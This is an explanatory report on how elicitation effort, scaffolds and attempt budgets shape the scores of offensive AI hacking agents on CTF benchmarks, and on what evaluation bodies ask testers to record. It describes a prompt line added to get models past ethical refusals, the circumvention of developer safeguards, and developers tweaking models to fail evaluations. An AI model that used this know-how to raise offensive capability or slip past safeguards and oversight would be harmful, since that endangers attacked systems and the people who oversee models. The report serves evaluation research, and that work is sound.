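# Reporting elicitation effort and scaffold ablations in studies of offensive AI agents

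## What an offensive agent's score measures

An offensive agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out hacking tasks in a loop of actions and observations. The model on its own only reads and writes text. Engineers supply the scaffold (called a "harness" in many papers from 2026), which is the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and eventually stops the run. AI developers, universities and government institutes test offensive agents to judge how much a model could help an attacker, and they usually report the result as a percentage next to the model's name.

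The percentage also reflects elicitation, the work people do after training to bring out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, an agent scaffold, and groups of model instances that criticise each other's work. The institute cites research estimating that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Elicitation effort is the staff time and machine time a team puts into this work before the reported test run. It can differ widely between two teams testing the same model, and readers who see only the scores can't allow for the difference.

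### One run, step by step

Most of these tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, hacking exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) turned 100 exercises from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, into a benchmark called InterCode-CTF. Each task has an instruction, some files and a flag that the model cannot see. In one example run, which takes six actions, the model receives a compressed disk image and an instruction that names the file to look for and a forensic toolkit that can help. The model writes a command to unpack the image. The scaffold runs the command in a container, an isolated environment on the test machine, and returns the output. The model then tries to install the toolkit, but the output shows that it is already installed. The model goes on to list the disk's partitions,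 locate the file, open it and submit the flag.

Even here, people had decided much in advance. The instruction points to the right toolkit, which the benchmark's builders had installed. They had also set a ten-turn limit and written the prompt that explains how to issue commands.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional-level competitions, wrote the loop down as three operations that repeat at every step t:

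- `r_t, a_t = Act(m_t)`
- `s_t, o_t = Execute(s_{t-1}, a_t)`
- `m_{t+1} = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t)`

Here m is the memory, the text the model is given; r is the model's response; a is the action inside that response; s is the state of the test machine; and o is the observation, the output that comes back. The model appears only in the first line. Engineers design the other two lines and also shape the first.

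For the Act step, Zhang, Perry and colleagues asked for a response in five fields: a reflection on the last observation, a plan, a thought, a log and an action. In early trials, models refused some tasks on ethical grounds, so the team added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was a cybersecurity expert doing a challenge. After that, only two Claude models still refused. The team capped each response at 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) but raised the cap to 32,768 for OpenAI's o1-preview, which often returned an empty response under the lower limit. Without the higher cap, o1-preview would probably have scored lower for reasons unrelated to its hacking ability. A starting prompt can also include technical help, as in an example from *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) that tells the model about two mathematics packages already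 in the container.

Execute depends on which tools the engineers provide, and Update depends on how much the model may remember. Cybench's agent kept only the initial prompt and the last three exchanges in memory, so it lost a clue from five steps earlier unless the model had copied it forward. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at first cut every observation on InterCode-CTF to 500 characters and later allowed 3,500.

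The loop itself can be worth a lot. *InterCode* (2023), the framework underneath InterCode-CTF, includes a test of database queries. GPT-4 solved 9.1% of it with a single answer and 73.7% when it could see the result of each query and revise, up to ten times. (The run ended as soon as an answer earned full marks, so the model never had to judge for itself whether it was right.)

The score also depends on how long each attempt may run and how many attempts the agent gets. Cybench allowed 15 steps. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that under InterCode-CTF's ten-turn limit, their agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. A team may also restart a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt works. This is measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the same scaffold, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks with a single attempt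 and 17.5% with the best of three. Money and token budgets (limits on spending and on the text a model may read and write during one attempt) have a similar effect. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave DeepSeek v4 Flash up to $2.10 per attempt on Cybench, and it solved 86.4% of the tasks. When they replayed the same runs with a cut-off at $0.80, the figure fell to 76.1%.

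Teams differ on what counts as finding the flag. InterCode-CTF gives 1 to an agent that submits the right flag before its turns run out, and 0 otherwise. Cybench also gives 1 if the flag shows up in an observation. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) counts a success if the flag appears in the model's command, in the command's output or in the model's own text. An agent that uncovers the flag on its last turn therefore fails on InterCode-CTF but passes under the other two rules. Teams also exclude different tasks from the total. Of InterCode-CTF's 100 tasks, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* leaves out 10 as faulty, while Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15, most of them because they needed internet resources that were unavailable.

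All these choices come before the run. People can also help during a run by giving hints or correcting a command, and some systems that Rodriguez and colleagues list include human feedback. Elicitation effort covers only the building and tuning beforehand. Cybench has a mode that falls between the two, in which the agent answers a series of guiding questions on its way to the flag. The researchers wrote the questions in advance, but the questions help the agent during the run. On single attempts, GPT-4o with the questions solved a task that had taken the fastest human team 52 minutes, while no model without them solved a task that had taken more than 11.

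### Three readings of one number

If a paper reports that an agent solved 40% of a benchmark, a reader may take the score to describe the model alone, the model in that particular scaffold, or the model plus whatever the team could add to it.

Leaderboards make it easy to read a score as a measure of the model, which is the hardest reading to defend. Kassianik and colleagues ran a range of 2026 models on Cybench in one simple scaffold. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before running any commands. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account, though the testers warn that the date and perhaps OpenAI's own systems had also changed. These scores are accurate counts of solved tasks, but the 0% and the 9.4% are close to worthless as measures of what those models can do.

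It is safer to claim only that this model got this score in this scaffold. Even that claim is narrower than it looks, because the models may compare differently in another scaffold. Zhang, Perry and colleagues ran two models in four scaffolds, with three attempts per task. In the standard scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied at 17.5%. When the agent could work in a live terminal session, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%. Those terminal scores amount to eight and four tasks solved out of 40, so chance may explain a good part of the gap. Still, someone who saw results from only one of these scaffolds would conclude either that the models were equal or that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice as good, depending on the scaffold.

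A scaffold can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common production setup in which the scaffold performs every critical step and the model fills in templates. Models score the same in that setup and differ only when they must do the work themselves. Scaffolds can affect measured propensity as well as ability. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments in which a production scaffold and system prompt could cut the measured tendency to attack systems outside the task more than 100-fold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, scaffolds often account for more of the variation in scores than models do. They regard a score as well defined only when it describes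 the whole agent.

For judging danger, though, it is often more useful to treat the score as measuring the model and the team together, since an attacker has no reason to stick to a benchmark's default scaffold. The score then estimates what skilled people can get out of a model, and it changes when they do more work. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite InterCode-CTF, where reported success rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of elicitation, though the model also changed. The AI Security Institute notes that attackers differ in expertise, access to computing power and ability to apply such techniques. Unless a study describes the team behind a score, it is hard to tell whether the result represents what an amateur could achieve or what an intelligence service could.

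### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

Two reports from 2024 show how these readings get confused. Their figures are now out of date, but the case is easy to analyze because the second team reran the first team's test before changing it.

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024) gave models small, mostly machine-generated programs with planted flaws and asked for an input that would exploit each flaw. In the buffer-overflow tests, the input had to overrun a block of memory and alter a neighbouring value. A model earned 0.5 for altering the value and 1.0 for setting it correctly. In the advanced memory-corruption tests, the input had to crash the program, with no partial credit. The model saw the source code and had to reply with only the answer, in a fixed format. It could not reason in writing, run the program or revise its answer. The team queried each model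 several times, averaged the results and concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reported results from a scaffold called Project Naptime. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. GPT-4 Turbo achieved both new scores, and Meta's team had also tested that model. This suggests that the scaffold caused the gains, but doesn't establish it.

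But many things had changed at once. The model could now reason at length over up to 16 steps. It had a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a way of reporting success that triggered an automatic check. It had 20 independent attempts and needed to succeed only once. On the memory-corruption tests, Google's team had also added AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches memory errors more reliably, which changed what counted as a crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 on these tests in Meta's paper. The 0.24 used as the starting point presumably belongs to whichever model did best there, so the headline comparison on memory corruption also changes the model.

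Fortunately Glazunov and Brand published intermediate results. For GPT-4 Turbo they run as follows.

| Condition | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Google's rerun of Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | – |
| Meta's prompt, new crash detection, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 |
| Meta's prompt, new crash detection, 20 attempts | – | 0.42 |
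| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

On buffer overflows, the scaffold clearly accounted for most of the score. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reach 0.20, all from partial credit, while one attempt in Naptime reaches 0.71.

The gain on memory corruption is harder to divide. The new crash detection alone accounts for 0.16 of the total 0.60. The split of the remaining 0.44 depends on which of the other changes is added first. Adding the 20 attempts first credits them with 0.10 and the scaffold with 0.34, while adding the scaffold first credits it with 0.04 and the attempts with 0.40. The scaffold and the extra attempts helped mainly in combination, so neither has a fixed share of the gain. Part of the gain also came from an easy unintended solution that Google's team found in some programs. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76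 to 0.55.

The table gives results only for Naptime as a whole. Glazunov and Brand report no run without the debugger, for example, and no run of Meta's test changed only to let the model reason, so written reasoning alone might have produced most of the improvement on buffer overflows. Even one extra sentence in the prompt, telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, raised another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 on those tests. Glazunov and Brand say that the project had been going since mid-2023 and drew on their experience of finding vulnerabilities by hand, but they don't say how many hours they spent or how many designs they tried. Readers therefore can't tell how long another team would need to get similar results, or whether it could.

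### Two errors of attribution

Without records of elicitation effort, a reader can underrate a model that nobody elicited well. Bhatt and colleagues judged the models of early 2024 by a test that allowed no tools or written reasoning, and within two months one of those models had full marks on part of it. A developer or government that had set its safeguards by the April figure would have relied on a score that reflected the answer format. The AI Security Institute treats avoiding such underestimates as a key priority.

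A reader can also mistake the engineers' skill for the model's ability. A chart of AI progress that included the April and June buffer-overflow scores would show a twentyfold increase in two months, though the model was the same. Google's rerun came close to Meta's scores, so GPT-4 Turbo had probably not improved in the meantime. Zhang, Xu and colleagues think that this mistake is systematic in leaderboards and that it distorts decisions about which models to fund and which agents to deploy.

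Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. The harder a team works to avoid underrating a model, the more the score depends on the team's work. Naptime's results also depended on the model, however. In the same scaffold, with the same 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.21 on buffer overflows, compared with 0.19 using Meta's prompt. The tools helped only a model that could already chain them together. This comparison is imperfect, because Glazunov and Brand expected the extra sentence in the prompt to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too but did not report a run that included it.

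## What evaluation organizations tell testers to do and to record

Several organizations that test AI models have published advice on elicitation, and most of it mixes two duties. Testers should work hard enough on a model that its score does not badly understate what it can do, and they should tell readers what they did to the model before the reported run.

People easily confuse adequate elicitation with disclosure, partly because one activity can serve both. A team that reads through its failed runs finds faults to fix, which improves its elicitation, and it can also publish what it found. But a team can do either without the other. Meta disclosed enough about CyberSecEval 2 for Google's researchers to rerun the test, though it had barely elicited the models. Project Naptime used strong elicitation but gives no record of the hours or designs behind it.

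Disclosure matters more than adequacy for working out how much of a score is due to the model. If readers know only that elicitation was adequate, they can take the score as roughly what skilled people can get from the model, but they can't tell how much skill that took. Outsiders also can't check a claim of adequate elicitation without knowing what the team tried.

### When to stop eliciting

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines in March 2024 that deal mostly with whether elicitation is adequate. METR wrote them for general autonomous abilities, not hacking in particular, but they apply fairly well to offensive agents. They aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work. That work might come from someone who steals a model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on chosen examples), or from users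 of a public model who try many approaches until one works. METR was also concerned that a developer could tweak a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while it keeps most of the underlying abilities. Active elicitation makes this harder to do undetected.

No team can do all the elicitation that attackers might attempt. METR therefore tells testers to do some basic elicitation, look at the failures that remain, and treat each failure according to how easily further elicitation would fix it.

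The basic work starts with fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. The team should then give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and keep going on tasks too long for its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. METR supplied some simple agents as a starting point but expected AI companies to have much better ones. A team with several versions of the model or scaffold should use whichever scores highest, or test only some and explain why it expects those to do best. Meta's buffer-overflow test, published a month later, would not have met the minimum for scaffolds, since the model could neither reason in writing nor run anything.

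METR sorts the failures that remain after this basic work into three types.

| Type of failure | What it means | On the tuning set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The failure has little to do with the model's ability, and an easy fix works on nearly every task | Fix or patch all of them | Fix and rerun, patch and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix, and more work may or may not help | Make a good-faith attempt to fix them | Let them stand |
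| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may do harm on others | Fix at least the five most important, or decide to patch them | Let them stand, or patch them if the team decided to |

(METR's step-by-step list also lets a team decide, while tuning, to patch over a real failure on both sets. That sits awkwardly with its rule that such failures stand.)

In Cybench, o1-preview gave empty responses under the lower token cap. METR would call these failures spurious, because the cap stopped the model before it could show its ability. The agent's short memory looks more like a tradeoff, because it saves space but sometimes loses a clue. Misunderstanding the mathematics behind a cipher is a real failure.

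METR gives some guidance for telling spurious failures from real ones in borderline cases. A behavioural failure is spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it, and if it recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, an agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are has a spurious fault, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates its token budget has a real one. For missing knowledge, METR's test is whether adding the same text to every prompt would solve the problem. By that standard, a prompt that lists the software installed in the container repairs a spurious failure, whereas Cybench's guiding questions, which the researchers wrote for individual tasks, would hide real failures.

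Letting a team count a run as a success can make the score depend heavily on the team's judgement. METR treats ethical refusals as spurious failures, and a team that counted every refusal as a success would turn Claude Fable 5's 0% on Cybench into 100%. METR surely had no such case in mind. Removing the refusals and running the tasks again would be far more informative, although an outside tester may have no way to do that. Readers can't interpret the score unless they know which remedy the team chose and how often it used it.

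On the tuning set, the team repeatedly finds the most important causes of failure, deals with them and reruns the agent. It may stop once it has fixed or patched every spurious failure and dealt with all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, it may stop after dealing with the top five causes.

METR doesn't explain why it chose the number five. A bigger problem for readers is that the rule counts causes of failure but ignores the work spent addressing them. A team with a mature scaffold might address five causes in a few days, while a team starting from nothing might need months, and both would comply. The count also depends on how finely a team divides its failures, since "poor use of tools" could be one cause or six.

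METR suggests that a third party check the process by reading the transcripts of the test runs. Every failed run should come with a summary of what went wrong, and the failure has to be of a kind the rules allow, such as one that never came up on the tuning set or one that the team tried and failed to fix there. A reviewer can't confirm such attempts from the test transcripts alone and would also need a record of what the team tried during tuning, which METR does not ask for.

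The team must also look for red flags. Success should fall as tasks get harder, roughly along an S-shaped curve. If an agent fails on easy tasks, the team may have elicited it badly, and if it succeeds on very hard ones, it may be possible to earn points with a lucky guess. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task might mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that the agent sometimes crashes. A much higher score on the tuning set than on the test set suggests that the team fitted the agent too closely to the tuning tasks. In that case, METR would ideally like the team to test a less closely fitted version as well. This is the nearest METR comes to asking for a component ablation, but its purpose is only to check whether the tuning did harm.

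METR worries most about scores that are too low. Teams have some discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but they may not use it to reduce the total score, and METR treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming. Teams also need specific evidence that a model memorised a solution, such as long verbatim quotation, before they may exclude the task. These rules make sense for a company that tests its own model for dangerous abilities, since a low score makes the model easier to release. Researchers who present a new hacking agent usually benefit from a high score, and the guidelines do less to restrain them.

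METR also recommends testing the procedure itself by applying it to a reference model such as GPT-4 and checking whether the score is about what one would expect. It also suggests trying a "password-locked" model, trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a certain password. A sound procedure should produce the same score with or without the lock, but METR did not make this a firm requirement.

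At the end, the team writes a report that explains why each imperfect test run fell short and discusses any red flags. The team also declares that it knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and doesn't expect another team to do much better on the test set. If it has added a safety margin for future improvements, it declares that the margin is large enough.

For the first declaration, testers need only vouch that they know of no approach that would predictably bring large gains within a week. METR accepts that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one of them might bring such gains. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the score, roughly as Google's researchers did with Meta's test. Meta's team could perhaps have signed the declaration in good faith, but two months later it would have looked badly wrong.

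METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation with this scheme, or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure form natural groups or respond to further work as expected. It based the guidelines on its experience of which failures had seemed easier to fix.

The UK's AI Security Institute published its own protocol in July 2025, after its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how the institute's researchers run elicitation experiments. The protocol is a checklist, and its advice on adequacy resembles METR's. The institute tells researchers to find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that could help. Its summary has no stopping rule like METR's, so each team presumably decides for itself when it has run out of promising ideas. The omission may be deliberate, since the institute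 describes elicitation as part science and part craft and expects its norms for the more creative parts to change.

How much elicitation is adequate depends on what a team wants to learn, according to a July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. A team that wants to know the worst a model could do should try to get its best performance. A team interested in everyday reliability should elicit the model only as far as needed to see how it would perform in practice. The Network also warns that a team can understate a model's ability by using default settings or misjudge it by overfitting.

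The document includes a check in which testers run a few tasks early and compare the results with scores from the developer or other published evaluations. The Network intends this mainly to catch faulty copies of a model, such as one that a provider has compressed too heavily. The check is less reliable for agents because a developer's score also depends on the developer's scaffold and tuning, so a large gap might come from a faulty copy or from a difference in elicitation.

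### What to write down

The AI Security Institute also covers disclosure, but mainly between colleagues. Its researchers report results in consistent formats and include experiments that didn't work, so that others don't repeat them. These records are close to a list of discarded settings, and outsiders would benefit if the institute published them with each score. The checklist also calls for a baseline. If a report gives the scores before and after elicitation, readers can see the total gain but not which changes produced it.

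The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of evaluation practices, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover both language models and agent systems. The intended readers are mostly technical staff who run evaluations at AI developers, companies that deploy AI and outside testing organizations. NIST took comments until 31 March, and the International Network was still citing the January draft in July.

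Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the draft practice by practice. According to the comment, NIST names four principles for designing an evaluation: comparability, external validity (whether the results hold outside the test), cost control and performance optimization. Performance optimization is NIST's term for elicitation, so adequate elicitation is one of four aims.

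Writing a new prompt for each model can make the results harder to compare, but giving every model the same prompt may put some at a disadvantage. The International Network, which builds on NIST's draft, advises testers to grade every model by the same criteria and to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn, since results from a poorly suited prompt are weak evidence of what a model could do with a better one. In a CTF challenge, testers would apply one rule for what counts as finding the flag but might use a different prompt for each model. Readers would then need to see each of those prompts.

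Judging by Princeton University's comment, NIST's draft gives more guidance on disclosure than on adequacy. NIST tells evaluators to document their protocol settings, track results and share details of the evaluation. It also tells them to consider reporting results for individual tasks as well as totals. NIST describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts would help readers of studies on offensive agents a good deal, because they show refusals, lost clues and flags that an agent found but never submitted. However, transcripts of the final runs don't show the prompts and tools that a team tried earlier and dropped.

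The Princeton researchers' own results are a reason to record prompts exactly. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Agents also failed, or took different actions, when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers think the problem is more widespread than NIST's draft suggests, and they want evaluators to run each task several times (they used five runs) and report how much the results change when the wording does. One of their benchmarks was a customer-service test, so the effect may be larger or smaller in hacking. But a paper that describes its prompt only in general terms leaves out details that may have affected the score.

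The International Network asks for the fullest record. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a shorter list of key practices and open questions that the Network's members published in February 2026 after a meeting in San Diego. In the July document, the Network tells evaluators to record what they changed in every iteration, why they changed it and how the change affected results. They should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final configuration. As in METR's scheme, they should tune on different tasks from the ones they report.

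Turtayev and colleagues, for example, allowed their InterCode-CTF agent longer observations. An entry for that change might give the old and new limits, the reason (presumably that the agent was missing useful output) and the score before and after. With a full set of such entries, readers could count the iterations, see how many brought no improvement and identify which ones raised the score sharply.

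The International Network also tells evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment. With the logs, they should store the model version, the company that served the model, the prompt templates, the settings for running and scoring, and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. They should also label each log as a debugging, tuning or final test run. Without these labels, an outsider reading the logs could not easily tell how much tuning came before the reported score.

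Another item, especially relevant to hacking, is that evaluators should document whether the developer's safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. If they tried to get around the safeguards, they should describe the methods and the effects. Without this information, a score can be misleading. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Cybench jumped after OpenAI verified the testers' account.

Even a complete record of iterations is limited as evidence about the model. It lists changes in the order the team made them, and the effect of each change depends on what was already in place, as with Naptime's memory-corruption score. Also, one change might take ten minutes and the next three weeks, and the Network's list would not show how long each took.

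It is also unclear how much of this readers would see. The International Network gives transparency as a reason for the records and wants others to be able to judge whether the final test was fair. But it tells evaluators to keep their full logs and does not tell them to publish the logs. A team could follow the advice and still publish only a percentage. The records would then help an auditor, or the same team a year later, but not someone comparing two papers.

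The International Network's glossary includes preregistration, which the Network considers best practice for AI evaluations. Researchers agree on their objectives and methods before they collect data, and in the Network's version they also draft and approve the planned experiments before they start setting up the model for testing. A published plan would let readers distinguish the changes a team had intended from those it made after seeing results. Elicitation is hard to plan in such detail because testers make many changes in response to unexpected failures, but a team could still commit in advance to a budget and a stopping rule.

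### Tests of agents

The International Network's document formally excludes agentic evaluations, including tests of tool use and long tasks. The Network says that many of the practices also apply to them, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the isolated environment in which they run. Researchers studying offensive agents can therefore adopt the record of iterations, but a study without one does not breach the Network's advice.

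The exclusion also leaves testers of offensive agents with little advice where they need it most. The document's examples of iterations are clearer task instructions, formatting that suits the model, and adjustments to settings such as reasoning effort. None involves adding a debugger, changing what an agent remembers or rewriting its stopping rule, although changes of this kind probably accounted for much of Naptime's gain. These changes are also harder to log, because a new debugger usually comes with new prompt instructions and perhaps a higher step limit, and the team has to decide whether to record one iteration or three. If it records only one, readers can't tell which part made the difference. A commit hash would let them find the exact code, but they would still have to work out what each change was for.

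For more on agents, the International Network refers evaluators to NIST's draft, an example protocol from METR and two academic papers. METR's elicitation guidelines have rules about scaffolds and tools that the Network's document lacks, but they don't require a log of iterations. A tester would have to use METR's rules to decide when to stop and the Network's record to document the iterations up to that point.

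The International Network's document also does not cover how to build new evaluations or interpret results. Many hacking studies introduce their own challenges, so they have no guidance for that part of their work. The lack of guidance on interpretation affects every study, because deciding how much of a score is due to the model and how much to its testers requires interpretation. Evaluators who follow the document would collect much of the evidence for that decision but would get no advice on how to make it.

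### Which records each organization asks for

Neither METR nor the International Network asks testers to report engineer-hours. The Network notes that evaluations take staff time and that outside evaluators are often short of resources, but it treats staff time as something to weigh when choosing how thorough to be. An evaluator who plans this way presumably has at least a rough figure for the hours, so reporting it would take little extra work. The AI Security Institute's summary of its checklist, NIST's announcement and the Princeton comment do not mention hours either.

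The table's UK column is based on the institute's summary, which is much shorter than the checklist, and its US column is based on NIST's announcement and the Princeton comment. The full UK and US documents may contain further instructions for testers.

| Record | METR, 2024 | AI Security Institute, 2025 | NIST draft, 2026 | International Network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-hours | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No; human time appears only as a cost |
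| Tuning iterations | No log, only a rule for when to stop | Positive and negative results, shared among staff | Tracking of results; no log of iterations mentioned | Yes, with the change, the reason and the effect |
| Prompt versions | No | Not mentioned | Protocol settings, probably including prompts | Yes, prompt templates and the code version |
| Discarded settings | Only a justification if the team tests some versions and not others | Negative results, shared among staff | Not mentioned | Yes, with reasons for the final choice |
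| Component ablations | No; a less fitted agent if the team suspects overfitting | A baseline, but no ablations mentioned | Sensitivity analyses, but no ablations mentioned | No, only the effect of each change |

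## Engineer-hours as a measure of human input

Engineer-hours are the hours of skilled human work that a team spends building and tuning its agent for a study. None of these organizations asks for engineer-hours, although hours are the most direct measure of how much work people put into an agent. Two teams could apply this definition to the same project and get very different totals, because it doesn't specify whose work counts, which activities count or when counting starts.

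### What to count

A team should count the hours of everyone whose work changes the agent, including students, contractors and volunteers. It should also state how skilled they are at hacking and at building agents, since few people are expert in both. For example, a professional CTF player may know which tool a task needs but take a day to connect it to a model, while an experienced agent builder might connect it in an hour but not know which tool to choose.

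Engineer-hours should include time spent writing scaffold code and prompts, as well as time spent reading transcripts to find out why attempts failed, which can take a long time. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute described a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 CTF tasks. Many of the transcripts were more than 10,000 words long, so staff read a sample by hand and then used programs to search for patterns. One model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. Three others called a tool in fewer than three-quarters of their messages, which the institute thought better prompts might improve. If a team uses findings like these to change its agent before the reported run, its engineer-hours should include the time spent reading.

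Repairs to the test are harder to classify. Fixing a dead server may raise every agent's score, so those hours are weak evidence about any one agent. A team should probably count them, but on a separate line. Hours spent writing the tasks or helping an agent during a run are not elicitation.

Engineer-hours also differ from calendar time. The five weeks of elicitation on InterCode-CTF could mean 200 hours from one full-time engineer or 800 from a team of four. Calendar time also includes nights when the test machines are running but no one is working.

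Two teams that each spend 20 hours can also end up with very different software if one starts with an empty file and the other with a mature agent.

### Two competitions in March 2025

Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research. Palisade and the hacking-exercise company Hack The Box ran AI tracks at two competitions, and Palisade published engineer-hours for some of the agents. The first competition, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), all of which agents could solve on their own machines. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, began a week later and had 62 challenges of many kinds and more than 8,000 teams.

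| Agent | Reported effort and starting point | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 developer-hours on a custom scaffold | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 developer-hours, starting from two existing agents | 19 | – |
| Palisade Claude Code | Off-the-shelf coding agent, prompted for CTF challenges; no hours given | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | None given | 19 | – |
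| Cyagent | None given | 18 | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | Scaffold from an earlier study; no hours given | 14 | 2 |
| Project S1ngularity | None given | 14 | – |
| Palisade Aider | None given | – | 3 |

(FCT was a frontier lab's entry and is probably Anthropic's, since Anthropic reports that Claude came 30th in this contest with 19 challenges solved, and FCT has the same rank and score.)

AI vs. Humans reports the same score for 17 and 500 engineer-hours, but this doesn't show that the other 483 hours achieved nothing.

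The test was too easy to separate the best agents. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its React&Plan agent would solve about half of the challenges, based on trials on older tasks. React&Plan solved 14, and four other agents solved 19. CAI might have been much better than Imperturbable on harder challenges, but this contest had too few of them to show it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a later paper about CAI, also interprets the clustered scores as a ceiling effect and treats speed as the main remaining difference. CAI captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. That is weak evidence for the value of 500 hours, because finishing times also depend on when a team starts and how many challenges it runs in parallel.

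The agents may also have used different models. The developers' own paper, *CAI* (2025), reports that CAI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Petrov and Volkov don't list the models behind the other entries, so a stronger model could have made up for less scaffold work, or more scaffold work for a weaker model.

The teams reported their own hours, and nobody explains what the figures include. Imperturbable's builder reported spending 17 hours on "agent design", which may or may not include reading transcripts. CAI is a general framework that its developers also use to look for flaws in real websites and apps, so some of its 500 hours presumably went into features that were useless for these 20 challenges.

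Imperturbable, by contrast, was tailored to the contest. Its builder wrote separate prompts for cryptography and reverse engineering, the only two categories, and repeatedly adjusted them. The changes discouraged the model from guessing flags, made it inspect each task before planning, and recommended tools it could use more easily. A few hours of work aimed at the tasks being tested can help more than weeks of general development.

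The result in Cyber Apocalypse seems to be the opposite, with CAI, the 500-hour agent, solving 20 of 62 challenges and off-the-shelf Claude Code solving 5. But much of the gap could come from one missing feature. Palisade's setup for Claude Code was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Claude Code could therefore attempt only roughly 21 challenges, and it solved about a quarter of those, while CAI solved about a third of the full 62. The missing feature might have taken an engineer an afternoon or a month to add, and readers can't tell from a total number of hours which of those hours mattered.

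CAI's developers also changed its design between the two events and stopped it after three hours in each, so it might have solved more if they had let it continue. They describe its runs in AI vs. Humans as mostly autonomous with minimal human supervision, so people may have given it help that the 500 hours do not include.

The competitions support the more modest claim that someone with access to existing agents could solve 19 of these 20 challenges with 17 hours of further work. Reported hours are an upper bound on the effort needed to reach a score from a given starting point, since a more efficient team might have done it faster. A low upper bound is useful for judging danger because it means an attacker would not need a large engineering team.

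### Reused scaffolds and code written by AI

Imperturbable's 17 hours leave out most of the work behind the agent, because the builder started with EnIGMA, a published research agent, and Claude Code, a commercial product. The forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that Claude Code's scaffold took at least ten times as many person-hours as those of two well-known research projects. Palisade's Claude Code entry may have needed very little new work because Anthropic had already done so much.

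Adding up every hour behind a reused product would be impractical, and outsiders rarely know the total. A team can instead name the product and its exact version, and count only the hours it spent on its own additions. Readers can then see that "17 hours" means 17 hours on top of EnIGMA and Claude Code. The figure excludes most of the total labour, but it is still useful because another team could start from the same software.

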